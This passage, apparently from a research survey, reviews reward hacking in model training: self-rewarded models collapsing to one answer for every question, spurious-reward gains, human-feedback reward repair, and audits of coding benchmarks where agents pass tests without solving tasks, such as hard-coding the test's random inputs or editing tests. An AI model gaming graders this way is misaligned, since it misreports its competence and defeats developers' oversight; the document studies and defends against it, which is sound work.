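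How much a model gains depends on what it can already do. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest. The average solution to the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, so some of the accuracy gain may have come from more solutions finishing within the limit.

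### The same answer to every question

These gains don't last when training continues on a large set of questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition questions. On two sets, the model matched the best accuracy it reached when trained on correct answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed.

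After the collapse, the model wrote an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This strategy maximizes the reward. A model that answers "12" in six of ten solutions gets an average reward of 0.6 on that question, but one that answers "1" to everything gets 1 on every question. The reward jumped at about the same time as accuracy fell, so a loop that kept the version with the highest reward would have kept the collapsed model.

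Confidence rewards fail as well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch* (unrelated to Everitt and colleagues' theorem of that name), tested three of them on small Qwen models. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps, then declined until it was below the starting level. They also counted right answers on MATH-500 separately from correct formatting, such as putting the final answer in a box. For Qwen2.5-3B, the counts were:

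| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would have recorded an improvement of 28 questions in the first 20 steps, but the number of right answers fell by two. The paper gives the last total of right answers as 235, although its breakdown adds up to 261, and both figures show a decline.

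Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little, presumably because they had fewer formatting errors to fix. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second look at a problem, became rarer during training. Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on far more mathematics, kept improving.

Better settings seem to delay the collapse without preventing it. He et al., some of whom had worked on TTRL, tuned five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. How the model collapsed depended on the reward formula. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition,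 because repeated text is easy to predict.

They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Gains from random rewards

He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the model's majority vote was almost always wrong and trained the model using those votes as labels. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, yet the model's accuracy on two other benchmarks had improved. This is hard to explain if the reward works by identifying right answers.

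Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, provide the most direct test of how much such gains depend on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including one assigned at random. The original abstract of *Spurious Rewards* gives these gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 27.1 |
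| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

Training with majority-vote rewards produced a gain of 27.1 points, but random rewards produced 21.4, so the majority vote shouldn't be credited with the full gain. Without a comparison to random rewards, a gain doesn't show that the reward carried any information about the answers.

Some of the gain may reflect a poor starting point. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt that gave no useful guidance but improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official scores and argue that training should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training.

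Random rewards don't help every model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- *The training algorithm favours habits.* The algorithm, GRPO, stops pushing once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, this can hold a rare token at 6% when it started at 5%, but a token already at 90% has no room to reach the limit. Shao and colleagues argue that this bias strengthens whatever the model already does often, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, think that the bias is too small to explain the gains. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a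 stronger model, because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.
- *The model has seen the test.* Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards prompt the model to retrieve stored answers.
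- *The model has an ability that it doesn't yet use reliably.* Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems too, so memorised tests can't be the whole explanation.

Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, which contained no information about the answers. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference came from what each version had already learned.

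Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, a later version of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The human-written instruction was evidently enough to bring out useful behaviour, but identifying the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

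### Predicting and delaying collapse

Self-generated rewards strengthen what a model already prefers, so the time before collapse may indicate how good those preferences are. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Under settings that cause fast collapse, this step ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, and measuring the collapse took less than a fifth of that training's computation.

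They describe this measure as needing no correct answers, but measuring the collapse step this way requires them, because they define reward accuracy as agreement with the reward that the correct answers would give. A developer without those answers would need another way to detect collapse.

Several remedies delay or avoid the collapse, and they differ in what people have to provide.

| Remedy | Result | What people provide |
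|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy peaks on a small test set | Accuracy stays near its peak | Correct answers to 1% of the questions |
| Take all votes from the original model, before training | Stable, with accuracy similar to continual voting | No answers |
| Train on the easiest third of the questions | Much later collapse | Correct answers, or only a ranking by size of majority |
| Train on 128 questions or fewer | No collapse in 600 steps | A small set of questions |
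| Have the model check answers against a rule | Better results than a confidence reward | A task with a checkable rule |

Shafayat and colleagues tested the first three remedies. Fixing the votes in advance works because answering "1" to everything then earns a reward only where the original model voted for 1, but it also preserves the original model's mistakes. The last two remedies were tested by He and colleagues, who suspect that training on a small set of questions changes the model's behaviour only locally, whereas sets of 512 or more push it towards a general habit.

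He and colleagues tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct. Around step 200, its judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit its own checks, but their accuracy recovered while its true performance kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues class this reward as external because it depends on arithmetic, not confidence. Arithmetic is enough to check a solution only because the puzzle defines exactly what counts as one.

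A program can also check a model's solutions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, which is the main weakness of voting, and how checking solutions with an outside tool can overturn that answer. But agents can also exploit a faulty external check.

### More reliable at what?

Making a model more reliable is different from correcting its objective. Rewarding agreement among a model's answers can help if its most common answer is right and the others result from slips or bad formatting. If its most common answer is wrong, the same reward makes the error more consistent. The votes could be identical in both cases, as in Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds.

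In the ten-sample example, the reward can also conflict with the designer's objective. Suppose five solutions share a wrong answer, four are right and the last one states that the problem can't be solved with the information given. A designer may prefer an honest admission of doubt to a confident error, but the vote gives the admission 0 and the error 1, so training will make such admissions rarer. To change this, someone has to decide how much reward an admission of doubt should get and include that in the reward function.

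Nobody supplied answers for the basic training in these experiments, but people still specified much of the setup. The DAPO problems come mainly from a website where students train for competitions, and their writers designed them to have definite answers. Voting requires a program that can find and compare those answers, and Shafayat and colleagues ignored any solution from which it couldn't extract one. Zuo and colleagues chose a training length for each benchmark, from 10 passes over MATH-500 to 80 over AIME, and some of their runs with other settings failed.

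People also had to decide when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the sudden jump in reward and the model's sharp departure from the original could have warned someone familiar with this kind of failure. Anyone reading a log of final answers would have seen the same answer repeated, but would have recognized the problem only if they knew that the questions had different answers.

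## What human correction adds, and how much of it is needed

In Everitt and colleagues' example, the robot could not learn from training whether the shower was the best place in the house or the worst, because the log was the same in both cases. A person can settle this with one comparison between a recording of ten steps in the shower and a recording of ten steps in the kitchen. Her answer depends on what she wants and not on the sensor, so she prefers the shower if it is the best place and the kitchen if the shower is the worst.

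A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of objectives that remain possible, so the answers to twenty perfectly chosen questions could pick out one objective from about a million. Published experiments have used anywhere from four written comments to more than 12,000 comparisons. Much of this variation comes from the form of the input and how the system chooses what to ask.

### Choices, criticisms and answers

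Choosing between two behaviours is the easiest kind of feedback for a person to give, because she doesn't need to read code or explain herself. But her choice doesn't show why she made it. If she prefers a car that drove both more slowly and more smoothly, she may care about speed, smoothness or both, and only further comparisons will show which.

A written criticism that identifies a specific fault, such as "It hops on one foot", rules out many rewards at once, and a language model can turn it into code. This only works if the person notices the fault and the model interprets the criticism correctly.

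Targeted questions can be efficient because the system chooses what the person evaluates. In the lava example from inverse reward design, the designer's reward already established that the robot should prefer dirt to grass but didn't cover lava, so one answer about lava would tell the robot more than a hundred comparisons of dirt with grass. But the robot can only ask about things it can represent. If it identifies terrain with a classifier trained without lava, it may mistake lava for a familiar terrain and never ask about it.

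### Repairing a reward that is mostly right

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this idea into an algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts from a reward function that a person wrote, the proxy, and assumes that the proxy is wrong in only a few places. It also needs a reference policy, which is any existing way of doing the task, such as a crude set of rules or an imitation of a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

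1. A standard algorithm trains a policy on the current reward.
2. The system records $k$ trajectories from this policy and $k$ from the reference policy.
3. A person compares every trajectory in the first group with every one in the second, which makes $k^2$ comparisons.
4. A neural network learns a correction $g$ from all the comparisons so far, and the reward for the next round is $r_{\text{proxy}} + g$.

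If the proxy rewards some behaviour too highly, the trained policy will learn to produce it, so the recordings in step 2 tend to contain the behaviour that needs correcting. The reference policy provides a contrast.

Comparisons alone don't say which number to change. If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B and the proxy ranks them the other way, the system could raise A or lower B. PBRR favours lowering B. Let $\tau^+$ be the trajectory that the person preferred in a pair and $\tau^-$ the other one, and let $g(\tau)$ be the total correction along a trajectory, with discounting. The network minimises

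$$-\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \log P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy right}} \big[g(\tau^+)^2 + g(\tau^-)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy wrong}} \big[g(\tau^+)^2\big],$$

where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability under the corrected reward. The first term makes the corrected reward agree with the person. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly, and discourages changes to the better trajectory, so the correction falls mainly on the worse one. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, which lets strong evidence override them. The penalties apply to whole trajectories, so they encourage the network to correct only the overpaid steps but can't force it to.

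An example adapted from two in the paper shows when this works. An agent chooses once among four options, and the reference policy always chooses C.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C (reference) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The agent first chooses A. The person prefers C to A, so PBRR lowers A's reward below 3, and the agent moves to D. In case 1, D is the best option, so one comparison is enough. A system that picked pairs at random from $n$ options would need an average of $n/2$ comparisons to get one that included A, or 50 if there were 100 options.

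In case 2 the best option is B, which the proxy underrates. The agent moves to D as before. The person prefers D to C, and the proxy also ranks D above C, so PBRR leaves the proxy unchanged and nobody sees B. The method finds behaviour that a reward overrates much more easily than behaviour that it underrates.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy, assuming the answers are error-free and every relevant pair is compared. The guarantee is modest because the reference policy may be poor. In case 2, the agent does better than the reference policy but still misses the best option.

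### Four simulators and no people

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on three environments from Pan and colleagues' study of misspecified rewards and on a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Pays for standing at a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
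| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Imitates a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Insulin | Cost of treatment instead of health risk | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| COVID | No political cost for lockdowns | Imitates real government policies | 6,241 |

The insulin task swaps the true and proxy rewards from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The two groups of researchers disagreed about what the patient needs most, and they chose which reward to treat as misspecified based only on that judgement.

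After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than every other method in all the environments except traffic, where it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every other method. In a repeat with nine runs per method, PBRR was statistically significantly better than each other method in at least one round in every environment except traffic, and no other method was significantly better than PBRR after the comparisons began.

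The rival method that learns from scratch failed on the tomato task. It saw many pairs in which the agent that visited more tomatoes won, and after about 1,800 comparisons it had learned to reward any step onto a tomato square, so its agent stayed on one tomato. Marklund and colleagues describe this error of treating a means as an end. A second rival did correct the written proxy, but it compared only trajectories from its own trained policy. These all went towards the sprinkler, so people's answers would have concerned only the tomatoes along the way, and the reward for those squares kept rising while the agent ignored the rest of the grid.

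Both competing methods also selected their questions, using the pairs on which several copies of the learned reward disagreed most. A question with an uncertain answer can therefore still be of little use, if it concerns a part of the environment where the answer won't change what the agent does.

PBRR needed a human-written proxy reward that was at least partly informative. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a randomly initialised network on the tomato task, the method no longer came close to the best performance. Replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference in any environment. Most of the useful prior information evidently came from the flawed proxy, not the reference policy.

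The researchers simulated every comparison in these experiments from the true reward, with some random errors, because collecting answers from experts would have cost too much. They also tuned the learning settings on data that included a policy trained on the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have, though the competing method that learns from scratch had the same advantage. Performance on the tomato task fell when they doubled the noise, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. Real people may also make errors that this kind of simulation doesn't produce, such as all overlooking the same fault.

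### People in place of a task score

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used real people. It keeps 13 populations of reward programs and has GPT-4 either change one component of a reward or combine components from two rewards.

Each of seven generations produced 16 rewards and 16 trained policies. Ten people then watched pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, chose the better one or declared a tie, and ticked boxes for what they liked and what needed work. The ticked boxes became sentences in GPT-4's next prompt. The choices became Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Every policy starts at 1500, and after each comparison its rating changes by

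$$32 \times (\text{result} - \text{expected result}),$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Beating an equal adds 16 points. Beating a policy rated 200 points higher adds about 24. A new reward enters its population only if its rating is at least the population's average.

A simple test of success can be a sound score and still be too hard to learn from as a reward. Hazra and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a hand-written score isn't a real alternative for tasks like driving, on the grounds that anyone who could write a good score could write a good reward just as easily. Their argument is more convincing for qualities such as considerate driving, which are hard to measure at all.

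The experiment also compared human and automatic feedback directly. The researchers ran both the REvolve search and Eureka's simpler search with each kind of feedback, on a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. In the automatic versions, a hand-written score ranked the policies and GPT-4 received statistics on the reward's components. People who had taken no part in the search then compared the best policies.

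| Task | Search | Rating, human feedback | Rating, automatic feedback | Implied share of wins for human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | REvolve | 1575 | 1529 | 57% |
| Driving | Eureka | 1499 | 1411 | 62% |
| Humanoid | REvolve | 1586 | 1514 | 60% |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 1557 | 1434 | 67% |
| Door | REvolve | 1594 | 1524 | 60% |
| Door | Eureka | 1522 | 1443 | 61% |

Human feedback raised the rating in all six comparisons, by 80 points on average. Switching from Eureka's search to REvolve's, with the same kind of feedback, raised it by 76 points. A better search therefore helped about as much as human feedback did, and on the door task REvolve's search without human feedback matched Eureka's search with it. Ratings stay close to 1500 when there are few comparisons, so the shares in the last column may be too low. Each search also ran only twice.

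The versions with human feedback also did better on the hand-written scores, which is more surprising because the automatic versions used those scores directly for selection. People therefore did more than change the target. The way the scores are calculated may be part of the reason. The humanoid's score is its average speed if it stays up for the full 1,000 steps and zero if it falls, and the hand scores zero unless it opens the door. Early in a search, when every policy fails, these scores don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but a person watching the clips can. Some of the advantage of human feedback may come from this finer grading, which a better automatic score could also provide.

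Human feedback can also capture qualities the score omits. The driving score is finer, combining speed and distance from the planned path with a penalty for crashing, but it leaves out smooth steering, even though the instructions to GPT-4 asked for it. The people comparing clips could mark down a jerky driver even if it earned full marks from the formula. They rated the best REvolve driver at 1575, almost level with a human driver at 1586.

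The human and automatic versions differed both in how they ranked policies and in what GPT-4 read before revising, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The Gran Turismo experiment changed only the written comments, and its agents kept to the racing limits far more reliably when a person wrote those comments.

### Four comments on a running robot

Ma and colleagues made considerable progress with written criticism alone when they used Eureka to train a simulated humanoid to run with a natural gait. The usual score for this task is forward speed, which doesn't measure how natural the gait is. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the automatic summary of training. The process took five rewards, with a comment after each of the first four, compared with up to 80 rewards in an ordinary Eureka search.

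The comments were deliberately colloquial, so that someone without technical knowledge could have written them. At one point the robot was moving in a crouch, a "duck walk", and GPT-4 added a stronger reward for an upright torso. After the next round of training the robot hopped on one foot. The person described this and asked for upright running, and GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally.

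Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained with the best ordinary Eureka reward. A large majority preferred this robot, although it ran somewhat more slowly. The automatic search that produced the other robot's reward had aimed at speed. This comparison of human and automatic feedback is narrow, because it covers one task and all twenty students judged the same two policies. The result is strong evidence about those two robots but weak evidence about how often four comments would be enough.

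The interactive version of Text2Reward, an earlier system, also relies on typed corrections. As Hazra and colleagues describe it, the system writes a single reward in Python, checks whether it improves on the previous one, and repeats.

On several tasks for a pair of robot hands, Ma and colleagues also gave Eureka a human-written reward as its first candidate. On every task, including those where the human reward was poor, the search ended with a better reward than either the human one or the one Eureka found unaided. They attribute this to people generally knowing which quantities matter but being less skilled at combining them into a reward. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that experts judged situations sensibly but wrote rewards that added up to the wrong behaviour. It also resembles the result with random proxies in PBRR, since in both cases a flawed human reward gave the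 search a useful start. But a task score still selected the candidates in the Eureka experiments.

### What people miss and what they break

The running robot also shows how a correction can undo an earlier one. When GPT-4 revised the reward to stop the hopping, it dropped two terms it had been using to discourage the crouch, the penalty for a low torso and a reward for height. The person noticed that the penalty was gone and asked for it back, and GPT-4 restored it. The height reward was still missing from the fifth and final version.

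Someone watching only the video could not have noticed the missing penalty unless the crouch had returned. The person must have read the code, or at least GPT-4's description of it, so they did more than their colloquial comments suggest.

Another fault in the printed code went uncorrected. One line should penalise a robot for having both feet off the ground, but it counts over all the robots in the simulation and subtracts the same total from each, so a robot that jumps loses as much as one that doesn't. The robot still learned a gait that people liked, so the fault may have done little harm in this case. But people commenting on the robot's behaviour couldn't have identified the fault, just as viewers couldn't see how hard the robot arm in the care task was pressing on the patient.

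Some faults also lie outside the reward. Hazra and colleagues reused their best driving reward to train a new car in heavier traffic. The car lasted 135 steps on average, while a human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the car's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, a problem that no comment on the reward would fix. The hand-written scores were nevertheless close, at 0.75 for the human driver and 0.68 for the car.

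Disagreement is harder to assess because none of these three studies reports how often its human judges agreed. In the Gran Turismo experiment, people agreed with one another on 79% of pairs. If every pair had one right answer and people erred independently, 79% agreement would mean each person was right about 88% of the time, and a vote among several people would remove most of the error. If people instead disagreed because they wanted different things from a driver, more votes would only measure how the group was split. Neither an Elo rating nor PBRR, which fits one reward to all the answers, distinguishes between these two cases.

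### Are a few well-placed judgements enough?

People may need to give very little feedback if the system requests it at the right moment. The feedback counts give this some support, but they vary enormously.

| Experiment | Human input | Amount | Source of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running humanoid, Ma and colleagues | Written comments | 4 | A person |
| Gran Turismo | Written comments on each round's winner | At most 4 sets per search | One of the researchers |
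| Hazra and colleagues | Choices between clips, with ticked boxes | 1,400 per search | Ten people per generation |
| Tomatoes and traffic, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Choices between trajectories | 722 in two rounds | Simulated |
| Insulin, same study | The same | 3,042 in two rounds | Simulated |
| COVID, same study | The same | 12,482 in two rounds | Simulated |

REvolve's 1,400 choices would take 23 to 31 hours of viewing if people watched the two clips one after the other. The computing took much longer. Each generation of the driving task ran for about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, which adds up to 5,600 processor-hours for a full search. Progress levelled off by the fifth generation, so the last 400 choices probably added little.

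Hazra and colleagues say that learning a reward model from human preferences needs far more data. They base this on the size of a general video dataset, 650,000 clips, rather than a measurement on the same task. In the PBRR experiments, methods that learned a reward from scratch received as many comparisons per round as PBRR, but their results were often poor or unstable.

PBRR's comparisons would be harder to collect. At one minute per comparison, two rounds would take 12 hours for the tomato task, 51 for the insulin task and 208 for the COVID task. Each item in the COVID task is a whole history of lockdown decisions, and few epidemiologists would spend five working weeks comparing them.

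Many of those comparisons are redundant, though. A round of the COVID task compares each of 79 trajectories with each of 79 others, so 6,241 answers cover only 158 trajectories. Someone who answered consistently could rank all 158 with about 1,000 comparisons, and the ranking would imply the other answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose these numbers partly to limit how often they had to retrain a policy. They did not look for the fewest answers that would work, so their counts are not a lower limit on what people must provide.

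The experiments with written comments come much closer to the optimist's claim. Four comments can improve a reward considerably when given to GPT-4, because its training already lets it roughly describe running and identify which variables represent a torso. PBRR's correction network starts with no information about traffic or epidemics and has to learn every distinction from the answers to its comparisons. None of these experiments gave a language model the comparisons that PBRR selects, so it is still unknown how far that would reduce the number of human judgments needed.

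The small counts also leave out what people had supplied before the first judgement. The running robot started from a task description, and REvolve's judges ticked boxes that somebody had written. PBRR started from a mostly correct proxy, and the test with a random proxy shows how much it depended on that. A few answers can correct a nearly right objective, but they couldn't have conveyed the whole of it.

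Designers may still need people's answers after the behaviour looks right. In the insulin task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on a repaired reward that had worked well, but for much longer than during the repair, and performance eventually deteriorated. The comparisons had covered only what the earlier policies did, and with further training the new ones behaved in ways that nobody had judged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise using the same amount of training as during the repair. A designer who wants to train for longer, or with a stronger algorithm, would have to collect new answers.

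## Finding and repairing faulty graders in language-model training

When developers train a language model to write code, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests, and the model earns a reward if its program passes. A faulty test may reject a correct program or accept a wrong one. Repairing either fault takes the same steps: noticing an odd result, looking at what the model did, deciding that the grade was wrong, changing the grader and training again. A person, a model or a simple statistic could do each step, though not equally well.

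### Two audits by OpenAI

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, with tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. It examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of them (59.4%).

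In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests covered work outside the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two other bugs.

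The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set, but the audit didn't cover 362 of the set's problems. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024 and missed these faults.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes that audit, in which models did more of the reviewing.

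| Step | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to review | A statistic: o3's failures over 64 attempts | An automated filter, which flagged 286 of 731 tasks |
| Examining the tasks | At least six engineers per problem | Coding agents, and separately five engineers per task |
| Deciding what was faulty | The engineers, with a second team checking | A researcher for the agents' findings, the engineers for their own |
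| Result | 82 of 138 faulty | 200 faulty by the agents' route, 249 by the engineers' |

These two counts are 27% and 34% of the benchmark, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task was never "not broken", so by their judgement the filter raised few false alarms. The other 445 tasks did not get this closer review, so the number of faults the filter missed is unknown.

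The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This fault may be harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of the missing check.

### What carries over to training

Both benchmarks are for evaluation, where a bad test gives a misleading score but doesn't change the model. In training, a bad test also affects what the model learns. If the test rejects every attempt, the model learns nothing from the task. If a few attempts pass because the model guessed a hidden name, training rewards the guess.

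OpenAI's way of choosing problems to review only partly works for training tasks. Reviewing the tasks a model keeps failing is a good way to find tests that reject correct programs. But a task that accepts wrong programs has a high success rate, so it looks easy. An implausible success is sometimes a clue that something is wrong. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the software's release notes.

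Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong programs in 5,016 recordings of a coding agent that developers had already used for training. Each recording had been kept because the agent's final patch (its change to the code) passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes, and 169 gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model, which wasn't shown the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 and added 32 more. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 6.4%, counting only patches that both models judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting those that either did. No person labelled any of the patches. One of the wrong patches checked for the random numbers that the test used and returned answers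 from a table.

The reference fixes also had faults. In 15 of the cases the first model labeled harmless, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. A program can detect that two patches behave differently, but deciding which one is right requires some understanding of the fix requested in the bug report.

Rajan doesn't claim that these errors made the trained model worse, and cites an experiment on basic Python problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

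### Repairs that need repairing

Rajan also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write new tests that would block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected a correct program. Some had simple bugs such as a wrong import path, and at least one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour.

A model judge was little help in sorting them. It rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Across all versions of the experiment, 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch could be checked by running the code, and 31 of those were correct.

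Running the code also allows a better rule, which keeps a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the same training data. However, the rule would still accept a faulty test that required the name `get_annotation`, because the reference fix uses that name.

People's repairs are also incomplete. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack them. For 23 of those tasks, it found wrong patches that passed.

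Such attacks can also raise false alarms. In an earlier test on SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 had to write patches that passed without solving the problem. When it couldn't see any of the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix itself.

### Attacking and repairing in turn

A single repair often leaves another way to cheat. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, therefore alternate between attack and repair:

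1. The system moves the tests to a separate environment that the agent can't edit, and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.
2. A language model reads the tests and tries to pass them without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds and a model judge confirms that it cheated, another model changes the tests or the list of files to copy.
4. The change takes effect only if a model reviewer approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a new honest attempt succeeds.
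5. The attacker tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

They used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to attack and repair 102 tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line. They then tested the graders against stronger models. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Graders | Successful attacks | Successful attacks when the attacker can read the tests | Successful honest attempts |
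|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After isolation (step 1) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the full process | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Full process without the checks in step 4 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Without the checks, the process blocked slightly more attacks but also blocked a lot of honest work. A search that counted only successful attacks would have selected that version. The new honest attempt in step 4 can reveal errors that the recorded solutions do not. In one task, all 11 recorded solutions passed after a repair, but a new legitimate solution failed because it needed a file that the system no longer copied.

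Opus 5 cheated successfully in 63% of attempts when it could read the tests, so the graders still had many weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues also haven't tested whether training on these graders produces a better model.

### Patching graders during training

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 256 programming tasks with eight known types of weakness, such as tests that the model could edit. They had first fine-tuned it on a mixture that included 3,000 examples of cheating, so the rates below are a poor guide to how often an ordinary model would cheat.

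Programs check the behavior of a passing solution for signs of cheating, such as changing a test or reading a file of expected answers, and rerun the solution in a clean environment. If anything looks suspicious, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a patch to the grader. The system accepts the patch only if it leaves the task description unchanged, the suspicious solution now fails, and the reference and earlier honest solutions still pass. The suspicious attempt keeps its reward, but the same trick fails once the patch takes effect.

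Lu and colleagues compared this with other responses to the same warning signs. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks with unrepaired graders that the trained model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

| Response to suspected cheating | Cheating during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give the attempt zero reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
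| Leave the attempt out of training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the grader | 0.06% | 46.7% |

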